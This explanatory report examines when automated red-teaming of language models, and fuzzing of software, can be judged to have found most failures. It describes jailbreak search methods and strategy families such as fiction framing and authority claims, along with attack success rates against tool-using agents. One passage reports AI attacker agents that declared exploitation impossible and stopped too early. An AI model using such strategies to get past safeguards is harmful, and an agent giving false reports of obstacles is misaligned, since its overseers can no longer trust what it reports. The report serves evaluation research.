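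The mix of strategies also changed. The first three attacker updates of each run produced 541 successes in total, and the last three produced 5,616 from the same number of attempts. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% of the successes to 63%. Attacks that claimed authority fell from about four successes to at most two, even though successes overall had risen tenfold. Those last counts are tiny, and the target had changed in the meantime, but they show how a search can lose a kind of failure while its success rate climbs. The runs narrowed in different ways. One ended with 79% of its successes in a single family of strategies, while another spread most of its successes over four.

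Tava lists several reasons for caution. The decision to stop at round 12 came after most of the results were in, which can make the statistics look stronger than they are. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and a program assigned the strategy labels without a human check. No comparison run used an unchanging target, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together caused the narrowing. The experiment also covered only single-message attacks.

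Searches that reward diversity, like those of Wang and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues, work against an attacker's tendency to narrow. If the attacker still narrows, its discovery curve flattens for a reason unrelated to the target. A frozen copy from the end of the search would be just as narrow, so it helps to save earlier copies and run them too.

Groce and Regehr recommend a remedy called swarm testing, which randomly reconfigures the fuzzer before each test so that its outputs don't all look alike. A red team could do something similar by barring the attacker from using a random selection of strategies on each attempt.

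### Old bugs in heavily fuzzed software

Software is a hard test of these ideas because fuzzers have run on some programs for years. If such long searches exhausted the bugs, a new method should find few new ones there.

ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, is an early example of heavily tested software in which a new search still found many failures. People had fuzzed and audited it extensively by 2017, and one person experienced in fuzzing had observed that the easy finds were gone. Gaynor recalls in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that Google's OSS-Fuzz service began finding security issues within hours of the program's enrolment. It eventually found more than 425 in ImageMagick and a closely related program.

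A fuzzer passes its inputs to part of a program through a short program called a harness, and it can't test code that no harness calls. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework, in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been running on GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of the code.

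In other cases the fuzzer's settings prevent it from finding a bug. One bug in the libxml2 library requires an input larger than 2 GB, while AFL limits inputs to 1 MB. A red-teaming program that caps prompt length or the number of turns likewise cannot find failures that require longer prompts or more turns.

New harnesses can find old bugs even in well-tested projects. Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024) reports that harnesses written by a language model found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for about two decades, and Google believes that no existing human-written harness could have found it. Another was in a function of the cJSON library that already had a human-written harness, so earlier fuzzing had tested the function without exposing the flaw.

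A flaw in the database engine SQLite involved both of Groce and Regehr's causes. Google's security research team, Project Zero (2024), used an AI agent called Big Sleep to find it before the code appeared in an official release. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the extension that contained the flaw, and another harness used an older version of the function. The researchers then ran AFL on a version of SQLite that included the flawed code, but the flaw was still too rare for AFL to find in 150 hours of processor time. They added that a fuzzer designed specifically for SQLite would probably do at least as well as their agent.

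In April 2026, Anthropic announced much larger results from its model Claude Mythos Preview, which looks for flaws by reading code and running experiments. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it found a vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. The flaw appears only when a file contains a value far more extreme than any in real videos. The model also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

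Those discoveries don't show how Mythos Preview compares with other models, but Anthropic also ran several of its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, at least twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. Since the programs and the scale stayed the same, most of the difference must come from the model. However, the number of crashes is not the number of distinct bugs, and the higher grades depend on skill in exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

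Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

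Epoch AI questions whether Mythos Preview finds more than earlier language models do. This does not affect the evidence that language models find bugs that years of fuzzing missed.

### curl after the nearly empty scan

Epoch AI's main counterexample was curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of code in May. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the curl security team accepted only one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, which had removed many of the easier bugs.

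Such a result is easy to mistake for exhaustion. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg writes that countless people later repeated that curl was among the most thoroughly checked code anywhere. Stenberg had been more careful when describing the scan, writing "We have not reached the end of this yet" and expecting researchers to find more by prompting existing models differently.

In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a coming release would fix 22 more vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year. Developers make about ten changes a day, so some of these flaws may have entered the code after May. Even so, Epoch AI's suggestion that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find is based on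 a single scan. A second scan with different instructions might have found some of the flaws that were discovered later.

Almost all of these discoveries were new examples of familiar types of error. Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, and Epoch AI notes that Mozilla had the same experience with Firefox. An archive with one cell for each general type of programming error would hardly have grown for curl in 2026, despite the 81 vulnerabilities.

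In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide for every program whether it behaves securely. This is a good reason to doubt that any list of flaws in a large program is complete, but it doesn't show that every program has more flaws, because people can prove that particular small programs are correct.

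### Changing the attacker

An evaluator can test directly whether an attacker has reached its own limit by running a different attacker against the same version of the target model, with the same descriptors and judge. If the new attacker finds new failures, the old one had reached its limit while there were still failures to find. Munshi and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared PAIR with MAP-Elites.

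The original attacker should continue too, with as many extra attempts as the new one gets. Otherwise, new failures might only reflect the larger budget, as Epoch AI suspects of the surge in reported vulnerabilities. It also helps to count how many known kinds of failure the new attacker finds again.

| Original attacker continues | New attacker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds little | Finds many new kinds | The original attacker was the limit |
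| Finds many new kinds | Finds many new kinds | The search had not saturated |
| Finds little | Finds most known kinds again, but little else | Few failures remain that either attacker can find |
| Finds little | Finds few kinds of any sort | The new attacker is too weak to tell |

Suppose a search has levelled off at 60 kinds of failure. In 5,000 more attempts, the original attacker finds one more kind, while a new attacker finds 14. If both were equally likely to make each discovery, a split this uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tests. Based on the original discovery curve alone, we would have expected about one new kind.

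To compare two scans properly, the same people have to judge both sets of reports by one standard. Stenberg describes a case where the standard changed in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In November 2026, another Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, nine times the five listed in the May report. The maintainers accepted five of the 45, compared with one in May, but they had raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities in the meantime, so the accepted counts aren't a fair comparison either. They classed 36 of the November reports as ordinary bugs, some of which might have counted as vulnerabilities in May.

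In red teaming, many attackers have their own judge to guide the attack. Evaluators can keep that judge and score all the responses afterwards with a separate one, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Evaluators should still read what the new attacker finds, because a judge that works well on one style of attack may make more mistakes on another.

The evaluator should review the descriptors before the test begins. If the new attacker holds conversations and the grid has no feature for conversations, the evaluator should add one and relabel both logs so that both attackers are still placed on the same grid.

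The evaluator can find out which part of the attacker limited the search by changing one part at a time. New starting examples are usually the easiest change, and they were enough to restart the Solidity search. After that, the evaluator can try new mutation rules, a stronger model, other languages and longer conversations. Changing everything at once is quicker and explores more possibilities, but it doesn't show which part of the original attacker to fix.

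A test that finds no new failures is informative only to the extent that the attackers differ. Two attackers built on the same language model and started from the same prompts will probably miss many of the same failures, and may refuse to explore the same topics. A skilled person is a better second attacker than a similar automated one, even with far fewer attempts, because people have found strategies that automated attackers did not.

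## Whether coverage tracks failures, in programs and in models

A search can cover every reachable cell or line of code and still miss failures, because a test can reach the site of a fault without triggering it. Software testers have measured how closely coverage tracks bugs, and the result depends on whether they compare one fuzzer at different times or different fuzzers with each other.

### Strong correlation, moderate agreement

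In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 open-source C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing of fuzzer and program. This took about 13 years of processor time and produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted the reports into 409 groups, and two engineers removed the remaining duplicates by hand, which left 235 distinct bugs. The main results come from the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found bugs.

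During a run, coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means that two orderings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated). But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by branches covered and once by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50.

Both results can hold at once, as a made-up example with two fuzzers shows:

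| Time | Fuzzer A, branches | Fuzzer A, bugs | Fuzzer B, branches | Fuzzer B, bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 1 | 3,900 | 2 |
| 6 hours | 4,300 | 2 | 4,100 | 4 |
| 23 hours | 4,500 | 3 | 4,200 | 6 |

For each fuzzer, the number of bugs found always rises with the number of branches covered, so the correlation over time is 1. Yet B has found twice as many bugs as A, even though A has covered more branches at every point.

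A high correlation between coverage and failures found within a run is weak evidence that one tracks the other, because neither total can fall. Likewise, in an ordinary MAP-Elites archive, the number of filled cells and the number of failing cells can only rise, so they will tend to correlate even if filling new cells does nothing to uncover failures.

Even when two fuzzers differed significantly in both branch coverage and bugs found, the one that covered more branches found fewer bugs on about 11% of programs. Böhme and colleagues found strong agreement between the two measures only for the 11 of 45 fuzzer pairs that differed on both at a very strict significance level. A very significant difference in coverage alone was not enough. There was a similar mismatch in at least one red-teaming comparison, where PAIR filled many more cells than MAP-Elites against GPT-OSS-20B but found half as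 many failing cells.

The fuzzers kept finding bugs after coverage had nearly levelled off, which matters more for deciding when to stop. They covered most of their branches in the first 15 minutes. After that, the number of bugs found grew roughly exponentially with the number of branches covered. Böhme and colleagues also cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half the bugs were found while branch coverage rose from 90% to 94%. They conclude that a fuzzer might still find new bugs when it can't cover any new branches.

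This happens because running faulty code often isn't enough to expose the fault. If a line divides by a number from the input, a test with the number 5 covers the line without causing a crash, because only a zero does that. Other bugs appear only after the program has run a particular sequence of statements elsewhere.

More recent work makes coverage look better as a way to compare fuzzers. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (*In Bugs We Trust?*, 2026) suspected that rankings by bugs found were themselves unreliable, because bugs are so rare. They repeatedly split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. The table shows the average correlations for the 2022 data, with one fuzzer left out, and for Magma, a collection of programs in which researchers had planted 138 known bugs.

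| First half ranked by | Second half ranked by | 2022 data | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In the 2022 data, coverage was a better predictor than bug counts of which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. So some of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found was probably noise in the bug counts. A red team that finds only a handful of failures with each attacker can expect similar noise when it compares attackers.

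These results support using coverage to choose a fuzzer, but not to decide that a fuzzer has finished, because a ranking of fuzzers doesn't show how many bugs remain. Even a perfect estimate of total coverage, without the false peaks seen in fuzzing, wouldn't show that.

### Four combinations

Groce and Regehr distinguish saturation of coverage from saturation of bugs, which gives four combinations. Each has an equivalent in an archive of model failures.

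| Coverage | Failures | In a fuzzed program | In an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The fuzzer is working, so keep going | New cells fill and new kinds of failure appear, so keep going |
| Flat | Flat | Improve the fuzzer or test another program | Change the attacker before drawing conclusions about the model |
| Flat | Rising | The coverage measure misses differences that matter | New kinds of failure turn up in cells that are already full |
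| Rising | Flat | The fuzzer is exploring code that rarely produces bugs | New cells fill with prompts that the model handles safely |

If the coverage measure is too crude, coverage can level off and make a fuzzer look finished while it is still finding new bugs. This can happen when the measure counts statements but the bugs depend on the order in which the statements run. The fuzzer may also get stuck, because it relies on new coverage to decide which inputs to keep. Groce and Regehr suggest restarting it from the same inputs or adding some from another fuzzer.

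MAP-Elites is less likely to get stuck in this way, since it keeps rewarding higher scores after a cell has filled. If a successful attack replaces a prompt that the model had refused, the number of failing cells goes up even though coverage doesn't. But neither number goes up when the search finds a second kind of failure in a cell that already holds one.

When testers fuzz compilers, coverage often keeps growing while few interesting bugs turn up. AFL can get stuck producing huge numbers of new paths, and Groce and Regehr suspect that most of these are different ways for the compiler to reject a malformed program. In their work on the Solidity compiler, no fuzzer ran out of new paths, even though more than a month of fuzzing had produced only a few bugs. Testers can reduce the problem by excluding some parts of the code from the coverage count.

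In red teaming, for example, the search on GPT-5-Mini filled much of the map without finding any failures. Adding prompt length as a third descriptor would create many more cells, and the search would probably fill them with more refusals. An evaluator who waited for coverage to level off would use most of the budget on those cells. The failure count is a better measure to watch here, provided that the judge can recognise the failures.

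### Neuron coverage

Evaluators have to invent an archive's cells, so researchers have looked for units inside neural networks that could serve the same purpose as branches in a program. Ordinary code coverage is of little use because a network runs the same code on nearly every input, and only the numbers differ.

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is a small unit of the network that calculates one number from the numbers it receives. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* is the set of test inputs and *a(n, x)* is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, then

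$$\text{Neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : a(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, could therefore distinguish between networks and between sets of tests.

The comparison with code is imperfect, though, because a neuron below the threshold can still affect the result. If the threshold is 0.25, a neuron whose output is 0.2 has run, whereas a branch that no test has taken has not run at all.

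Later versions of neuron coverage record more detail. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another, boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall outside that range. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a fuzzer that uses coverage to guide its search for errors in neural networks, the first of its kind as far as its developers knew.

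Critics soon questioned whether these coverage measures helped to find defects. One early critique is titled after its main finding, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Most of this work studied image classifiers, so *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

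One experiment started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 slightly altered copies. The alterations left the model's answer unchanged in the first version of the experiment and caused it to make a mistake in the second. If coverage tracked errors, it should have risen much more in the second version.

Ren and colleagues calculate that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless ones. In the group of models that includes Llama 2, for instance, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless alterations and 22.1 with those that caused errors. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage did rise more when inputs caused errors, but it rose almost as much with any new input.

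The measures also had some of the same problems as an archive's grid. The original 5,000 inputs covered 83% of BERT's neurons at the highest threshold and 100% at the lowest, where no further test could raise the figure. One newer measure, which depends on how much the neurons' outputs vary, could fall when Ren and colleagues added tests. A revised version ignores inputs that would lower the result, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

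Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it correctly ranked a varied set of inputs above sets made by altering a few examples. Using coverage to guide the search for errors produced only 4.56% more successful attacks according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% according to its introduction.

The models were fairly old, released between 2018 and 2023, and most of the errors were wrong classifications rather than harmful responses. Still, the experiment has the right kind of control, because comparing errors only with the original inputs would have made coverage look like a good detector of errors.

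### Coverage criteria for language models

Some of these measures are also impractical for large language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries. They therefore ruled out measures that require each neuron's range over the whole training set and selected five feasible ones.

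Zhou and colleagues found that neuron coverage differed clearly between normal queries and jailbreaks, and they used the difference to build a detector that classified queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Ren and colleagues made a different comparison, so their result does not necessarily conflict with this one. They compared similar alterations of the same texts, whereas normal queries and jailbreaks differ in topic and wording as well as in whether the model fails.

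In a preliminary experiment on Llama 2-chat 7B, Zhou and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmful requests that the model should refuse. The model's internal states for the two groups were similar in the early layers and gradually separated in the later ones, so they contain information that distinguishes the groups. However, only the jailbreaks included an added string of text, so part of the separation may reflect the string's presence rather than its success. Detecting a jailbreak is also a different task from showing that a set of tests has covered most of the ways to cause one.

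Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ignore most of the neurons and measure only activity related to safety:

1. Run a small set of harmful prompts through the model and record its internal state for each, as a list of numbers.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main directions in which these states vary.
3. Measure how far each test prompt moves the internal state along each direction.
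4. Calculate coverage from these measurements, for single directions and for combinations of them.

The third step uses the formula

$$f_j(x) = v_j^T\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where *h(x)* is the internal state for prompt *x*, *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the average state for the harmful prompts, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*-th direction.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that rises when tests include effective jailbreaks, but not when they include harmless prompts or reworded copies of existing prompts. They argue that neuron coverage can't avoid rising with harmless prompts, because any change in meaning activates different neurons, whether or not it relates to safety. They report that their own measure meets all three requirements.

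This improves on counting all neurons, but the harmful prompts in the first step determine what the measure can detect. If none of them involve fraud, there may be no direction for fraud, just as a grid may have no row for it. The method also measures the model's internal state when it reads the prompt, and a state that reflects a harmful request could presumably lead to a refusal as easily as to a harmful response. Outsiders without access to a model's internals can't use the method.

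Another possible unit of coverage is a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured how many of these features activated at least once as the number of prompts grew. For several autoencoders trained on a model's first layer, roughly 16,000 prompts were enough to activate more than 99% of the features. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features are rare and others may never activate. These "dead" features resemble unreachable code, so an evaluator can't tell from an inactive feature whether the tests have missed something.

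### What an empty cell implies

Code coverage can identify definite gaps in testing, which none of these measures can fully do. If no test has run a piece of code, no test can have triggered a bug in it, whichever fuzzer the testers used and however good they are at recognising failures. A gap may be harmless if no input can reach the code.

Full coverage can miss even simple bugs. *LM2Alloy* (2026) describes one in Flipper, a software library that should have rejected duplicate names but had no code to do so. Because the check was missing, tests could run every line of the library without revealing the bug.

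Descriptor coverage differs from code coverage in several ways that weaken what an evaluator can conclude from an empty cell.

| | Code coverage | Descriptor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the units? | The programmers, by writing the code | The evaluator, by choosing features and dividing them into cells |
| Is the total bounded? | Yes, though some units may be unreachable | Only on a fixed grid, where the evaluator has chosen the total |
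| Does repeating a test give the same result? | Usually, unless the program depends on timing or chance | Not always, since the model's response and the classifier's label can vary |
| Must a test reach a unit to reveal a failure there? | Yes | Only in the sense of labelling, since a test in another cell may reveal the same weakness |
| What happens after an update? | The list of units changes, and developers can see which code is new | The cells stay the same, but any response may have changed |

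The fourth row matters most. Each branch is a separate piece of code, but a language model has no separate part for each cell of a grid. Suppose the cell for fraud and role play on Rainbow Teaming's 10 × 10 grid is empty, but the model has resisted role play in the nine other risk categories and fraud in the nine other attack styles. The evaluator has probably tested much of what would matter in the empty cell. The model might still fail there, but the empty cell is much weaker evidence of a gap in testing than an unexecuted branch.

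A cell may be empty even though the search tried prompts aimed at it. The classifier may have put those prompts in the wrong cell or, if the descriptor depends on the response, the model may never have produced that kind of harmful response, which is what its developers want.

The last row shows a different risk. After a model update, the old archive looks as full as before, even though its entries describe the previous version. New code in a software update, by contrast, shows up as uncovered until someone tests it.

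The descriptors most like code coverage are properties of a test that a program can record without a classifier and that some failures require. The number of turns in a conversation is an example, since single-turn tests can't reveal a failure that needs several turns.

The tools available to an agent also limit which failures testing can find. Suppose an agent has 12 tools in normal use but only nine during testing. No test could have shown it misusing the other three, however the judge works. If some failures require two different tools in a particular order, the tests could have included at most 72 of the 132 possible ordered pairs. The evaluator should record which tools were available, not just which ones the agent used, because an agent that never used a payment tool may have resisted every attempt to make it do so, or may not have had the tool.

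Written requirements are a less certain basis for measuring coverage. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes using them to measure how thoroughly tests cover software that a language model has written from a prompt. A test covers a requirement if emphasising that requirement in the prompt makes a language model assign the test a higher probability. Evaluators could use each rule in a developer's safety policy as a cell. An empty cell would then suggest that nobody has tested that rule, but only if the language model has matched tests to rules correctly.

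Coverage of attack style and indirectness is much less like code coverage. Two reasonable classifiers can label the same prompt differently, for example as role play or not, so whether a cell counts as empty may depend on which classifier is used.

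## Stopping rules and independent checks

Coverage can't show that no failures remain, but every search has to stop at some point. The simplest stopping rules use only the search's own record. Stronger checks compare separate searches or test whether the search can find failures planted on purpose.

### Waiting for a quiet period

*Green Fuzzing* (Lipp, Elsner and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers usually stop fuzzing when the number of crashes or the amount of covered code hasn't grown for a certain time. They often prefer to track coverage, because a fuzzer may take a while to reach the first vulnerable code, and a rule based on crashes could end the run before then.

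A red team could use the same rule and stop after 1,000 attempts in a row without a new kind of failure. Suppose the search still finds new kinds at a steady average rate of one in 500 attempts. Each wait for a new kind then has a 13.5% chance of lasting 1,000 attempts, so the rule would end the search after about six more finds on average. If the rule required 5,000 attempts instead, each wait would have only a one-in-22,000 chance of ending this search. But a search that finds a new kind once in 2,500 attempts would still have a 13.5% chance of ending at each wait. The number of attempts required determines how rare discoveries must become before the search is likely to stop, and gives no information about failures rarer than that.

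A quiet period is weaker evidence that new failures have run out if it also triggered the end of the search. If an evaluator decides in advance to run 1,000 attempts with a fixed attacker and finds nothing new, the chance that the next attempt finds a new failure is probably below 0.3%. The evaluator can't rely on this bound after checking continuously and stopping at a quiet stretch, because that stretch was selected for being unusually quiet. Running a fresh batch after stopping removes this bias.

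A stuck attacker also has periods when it finds nothing new. On the video program ffmpeg, a rule that could stop the fuzzer while coverage was still growing slowly would have done so on the first day, before a large jump in coverage.

Some attackers are AI agents that announce when they have finished, but that announcement is also a poor stopping point. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), researchers told two such models to continue after they had stopped trying to exploit software flaws, and both achieved more. As the runs went on, the stop messages came in bursts, after which the models rarely made further progress in the same conversation. The researchers improved the results again by condensing the conversation at that point and relabelling the model's claims of impossibility as unproven.

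### Requiring several measures to settle

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a stricter rule for testing self-driving software in simulated traffic. A generative model produces the traffic, and each simulated drive is called a trace. After *n* traces, the tester may stop if the last *w* traces meet these conditions:

$$\Delta C_{\text{valid}}(n,w) < \epsilon_c \qquad \Delta F_{\text{valid}}(n,w) < \epsilon_f \qquad \text{width}\big(\hat p_{\text{fail}}(n)\big) < \epsilon_p$$

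Here Δ*C* is the growth in coverage and Δ*F* is the number of new failure modes. The last condition limits the width of the confidence interval for the failure rate. The tester chooses all three tolerances. The rule also allows stopping only if no required cell has an unresolved gap and few of the traces are artifacts. Artifacts are events caused by the simulator, such as an emergency stop where the map has a broken road.

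Excluding artifacts is important because they can outnumber valid failures. Of 1,219 events from one simulator, 690 were artifacts. When a program selected 100 of the 1,219 events for coverage alone, 58 were artifacts or otherwise invalid, and only 17 were valid failures.

The interval condition prevents a search from stopping after a handful of attempts, but it applies to the overall failure rate, not the number of kinds of failure. If a target model fails on 30% of 10,000 attempts, the 95% interval is less than two percentage points wide, even if every failure is of the same kind. An attacker that keeps repeating one successful trick can therefore meet all three conditions while other kinds of failure remain unseen.

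Cui and colleagues tried a version of the rule on an artificial pool of traces. It stopped after 66 traces. Selection for coverage alone reached higher coverage, but it needed 109 traces and included some invalid ones. They describe this version of the rule in terms of coverage, new failure modes and artifacts, and don't mention the interval. The interval would have been wide. For example, if 3 of 66 randomly chosen traces were failures, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 13%.

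The result is also partly due to how the program chose the traces. It first took the ones that scored best for risk, realism and added coverage, so the coverage curve was likely to flatten early. The failure rate among traces chosen for their risk also doesn't estimate the software's overall failure rate. Counting new failure modes requires a reliable way to recognise duplicates, but in a check of 141 traces, the labels matched exactly for only 41%, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. Cui and colleagues don't claim that their results show how much testing is enough.

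### Watching risky code or the fuzzer itself

Lipp and colleagues' own rule excludes code that is unlikely to contain a vulnerability. They trained classifiers on software with known vulnerabilities to predict which functions are vulnerable, using static analysis warnings and standard software metrics. The fuzzer stops when it no longer reaches new functions predicted to be vulnerable.

In tests covering 1,280 runs on 30 C programs with 240 security bugs, the rule would have ended 24-hour runs 6 to 12 hours earlier than rules based on crashes or ordinary function coverage, and would have missed fewer than 0.5 of 12.5 bugs on average. That is a good trade-off for someone with many programs to test. But an average just under 0.5 could mean one missed bug in almost every second run, so the result is less reassuring for someone who wants to claim that a program has no bugs left.

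The rule stops fuzzing too early when a bug is in a function that the classifier labels safe, or when the fuzzer has reached a vulnerable function but hasn't yet triggered the bug. A red team could adapt the rule by counting only the cells where similar models have failed before, but it would then leave out any kind of failure that no earlier model had shown.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Applicability of Benford's Law to Detect Saturation in Fuzzing*, suggest a test that doesn't use coverage at all. Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit *d* comes first with probability

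$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Lee and colleagues reason that a greybox fuzzer favours some stored inputs while it is making progress. At saturation it has none left to favour, so it behaves more like a blackbox fuzzer. Numbers that recur during fuzzing, such as how many bytes the fuzzer changes, should then follow Benford's law. They set out to test this hypothesis with AFL++ on 29 programs.

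Even if the pattern proves reliable, it would indicate the state of the fuzzer, not how many bugs remain. A fuzzer stuck behind an obstacle may also have no promising inputs to favour, so the test could end a run shortly before the fuzzer got past the obstacle.

### Attempts until the first failure

An evaluator can measure how many attempts it takes to break each case instead of counting new kinds of failure. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a treatment, including patients who are still alive when the study ends. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that use tools. For each of 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks, an attacker program tries up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and moves on to the next prompt as soon as one strategy succeeds.

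They estimate the results with the Kaplan-Meier formula:

$$\text{Dis}(s) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{s}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here *d<sub>j</sub>* is the number of cases that first break at strategy *j*, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number still unbroken and under test just before it. Dis(*s*) is the estimated share of cases that break within *s* strategies.

A case that is still unbroken when the search ends is censored, meaning its breaking point, if it has one, lies beyond the last attempt. Counting such cases as safe can be badly wrong. If each strategy has an independent 5% chance of breaking a case, the case has a 60% chance of surviving ten strategies but only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100.

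Talokar and colleagues gave each unbroken case the same ten strategies, so their formula gives the same result as dividing the broken cases by the total. The formula makes a difference when some cases receive more attempts than others, as cells in an archive do. Suppose an attacker tries 100 cells once and breaks 20. It then retries 40 of the unbroken cells, breaks 10 of them, and abandons the other 40. Counting the abandoned cells as safe gives a failure rate of 30%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate for two attempts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. This assumes the abandoned cells were about as easy to break as the ones the attacker retried. If the attacker abandoned them because they looked hopeless, 40% is probably too high.

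After ten strategies, the attacker had broken between 83% and 87% of the cases for Qwen3-Next, depending on whether the prompts named the tools to use, and between 26% and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 70% of the Claude cases are therefore censored. For Claude, a separate score for how much of the harmful task the agent completed rose from 28.0 with five strategies to 32.3 with ten, which suggests that ten strategies weren't enough to exhaust the attacker.

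Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up Dis(*s*) over all ten strategies. If half the cases break on the first strategy and none later, the sum is 5. If the same half all break on the tenth, it is 0.5. The sum distinguishes between models that end with the same success rate but take different numbers of strategies to break.

A flat survival curve, like a flat discovery curve, can't rule out rare failures. If half the cases break easily and the other half never break, the curve levels off at 50%. Over ten strategies, it would almost always look the same if each case in the other half had a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking per strategy. The method also stops testing a case after its first failure, so it can't show how many kinds of failure that case has.

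### Agreement between separate runs

An evaluator can learn more from several searches than from one search of the same total length by comparing their results. *Developing and Evaluating Objective Termination Criteria for Random Testing* (Tramontana et al., 2019) splits random software testing into *k* independent sessions. Its "All Equivalent" rule stops testing when every session has covered exactly the same code. Its less strict "All Included in One" rule stops testing when one session has covered all the code that any session has covered.

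They ran 36 experiments on Java programs. The first rule generally stopped the sessions when coverage was at or very near the level where further testing added nothing. The second could stop earlier but didn't always reach that level. Groce and Regehr point out that the sessions could be compared by the bugs found instead of by code coverage. Increasing *k* delays the stop but gives more confidence in it.

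For a red team, this would mean running perhaps five searches and stopping when all five have found the same kinds of failure. The rule is demanding, because all five must continue if even one has missed a kind that another found. Three searches of Mistral Large 3 by Munshi and colleagues varied widely in coverage, so they would have been far from agreement. Random judging errors could prevent the searches from ever agreeing, since each would collect different false failures.

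Searches can agree even when rare failures remain. If five searches of 10,000 attempts each have found everything else, a kind of failure with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has a 95% chance of being missed by all five. If there were 100 such kinds, though, the chance of missing all of them would be below 1%. Agreement is therefore good evidence against there being many such kinds, provided that the attacker can produce them.

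Agreement between searches shows very little if they share a blind spot. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, had several AI configurations review ten small JavaScript projects five times each and compared the results with 44 findings from its own scanner. In all five reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort recovered every scanner finding in ten of the 17 vulnerability classes and none in four others. The reviews therefore agreed completely in 14 classes, including the four where they missed everything the scanner had reported. Some of the scanner's findings may not be real vulnerabilities, but agreement between the reviews is not evidence either way.

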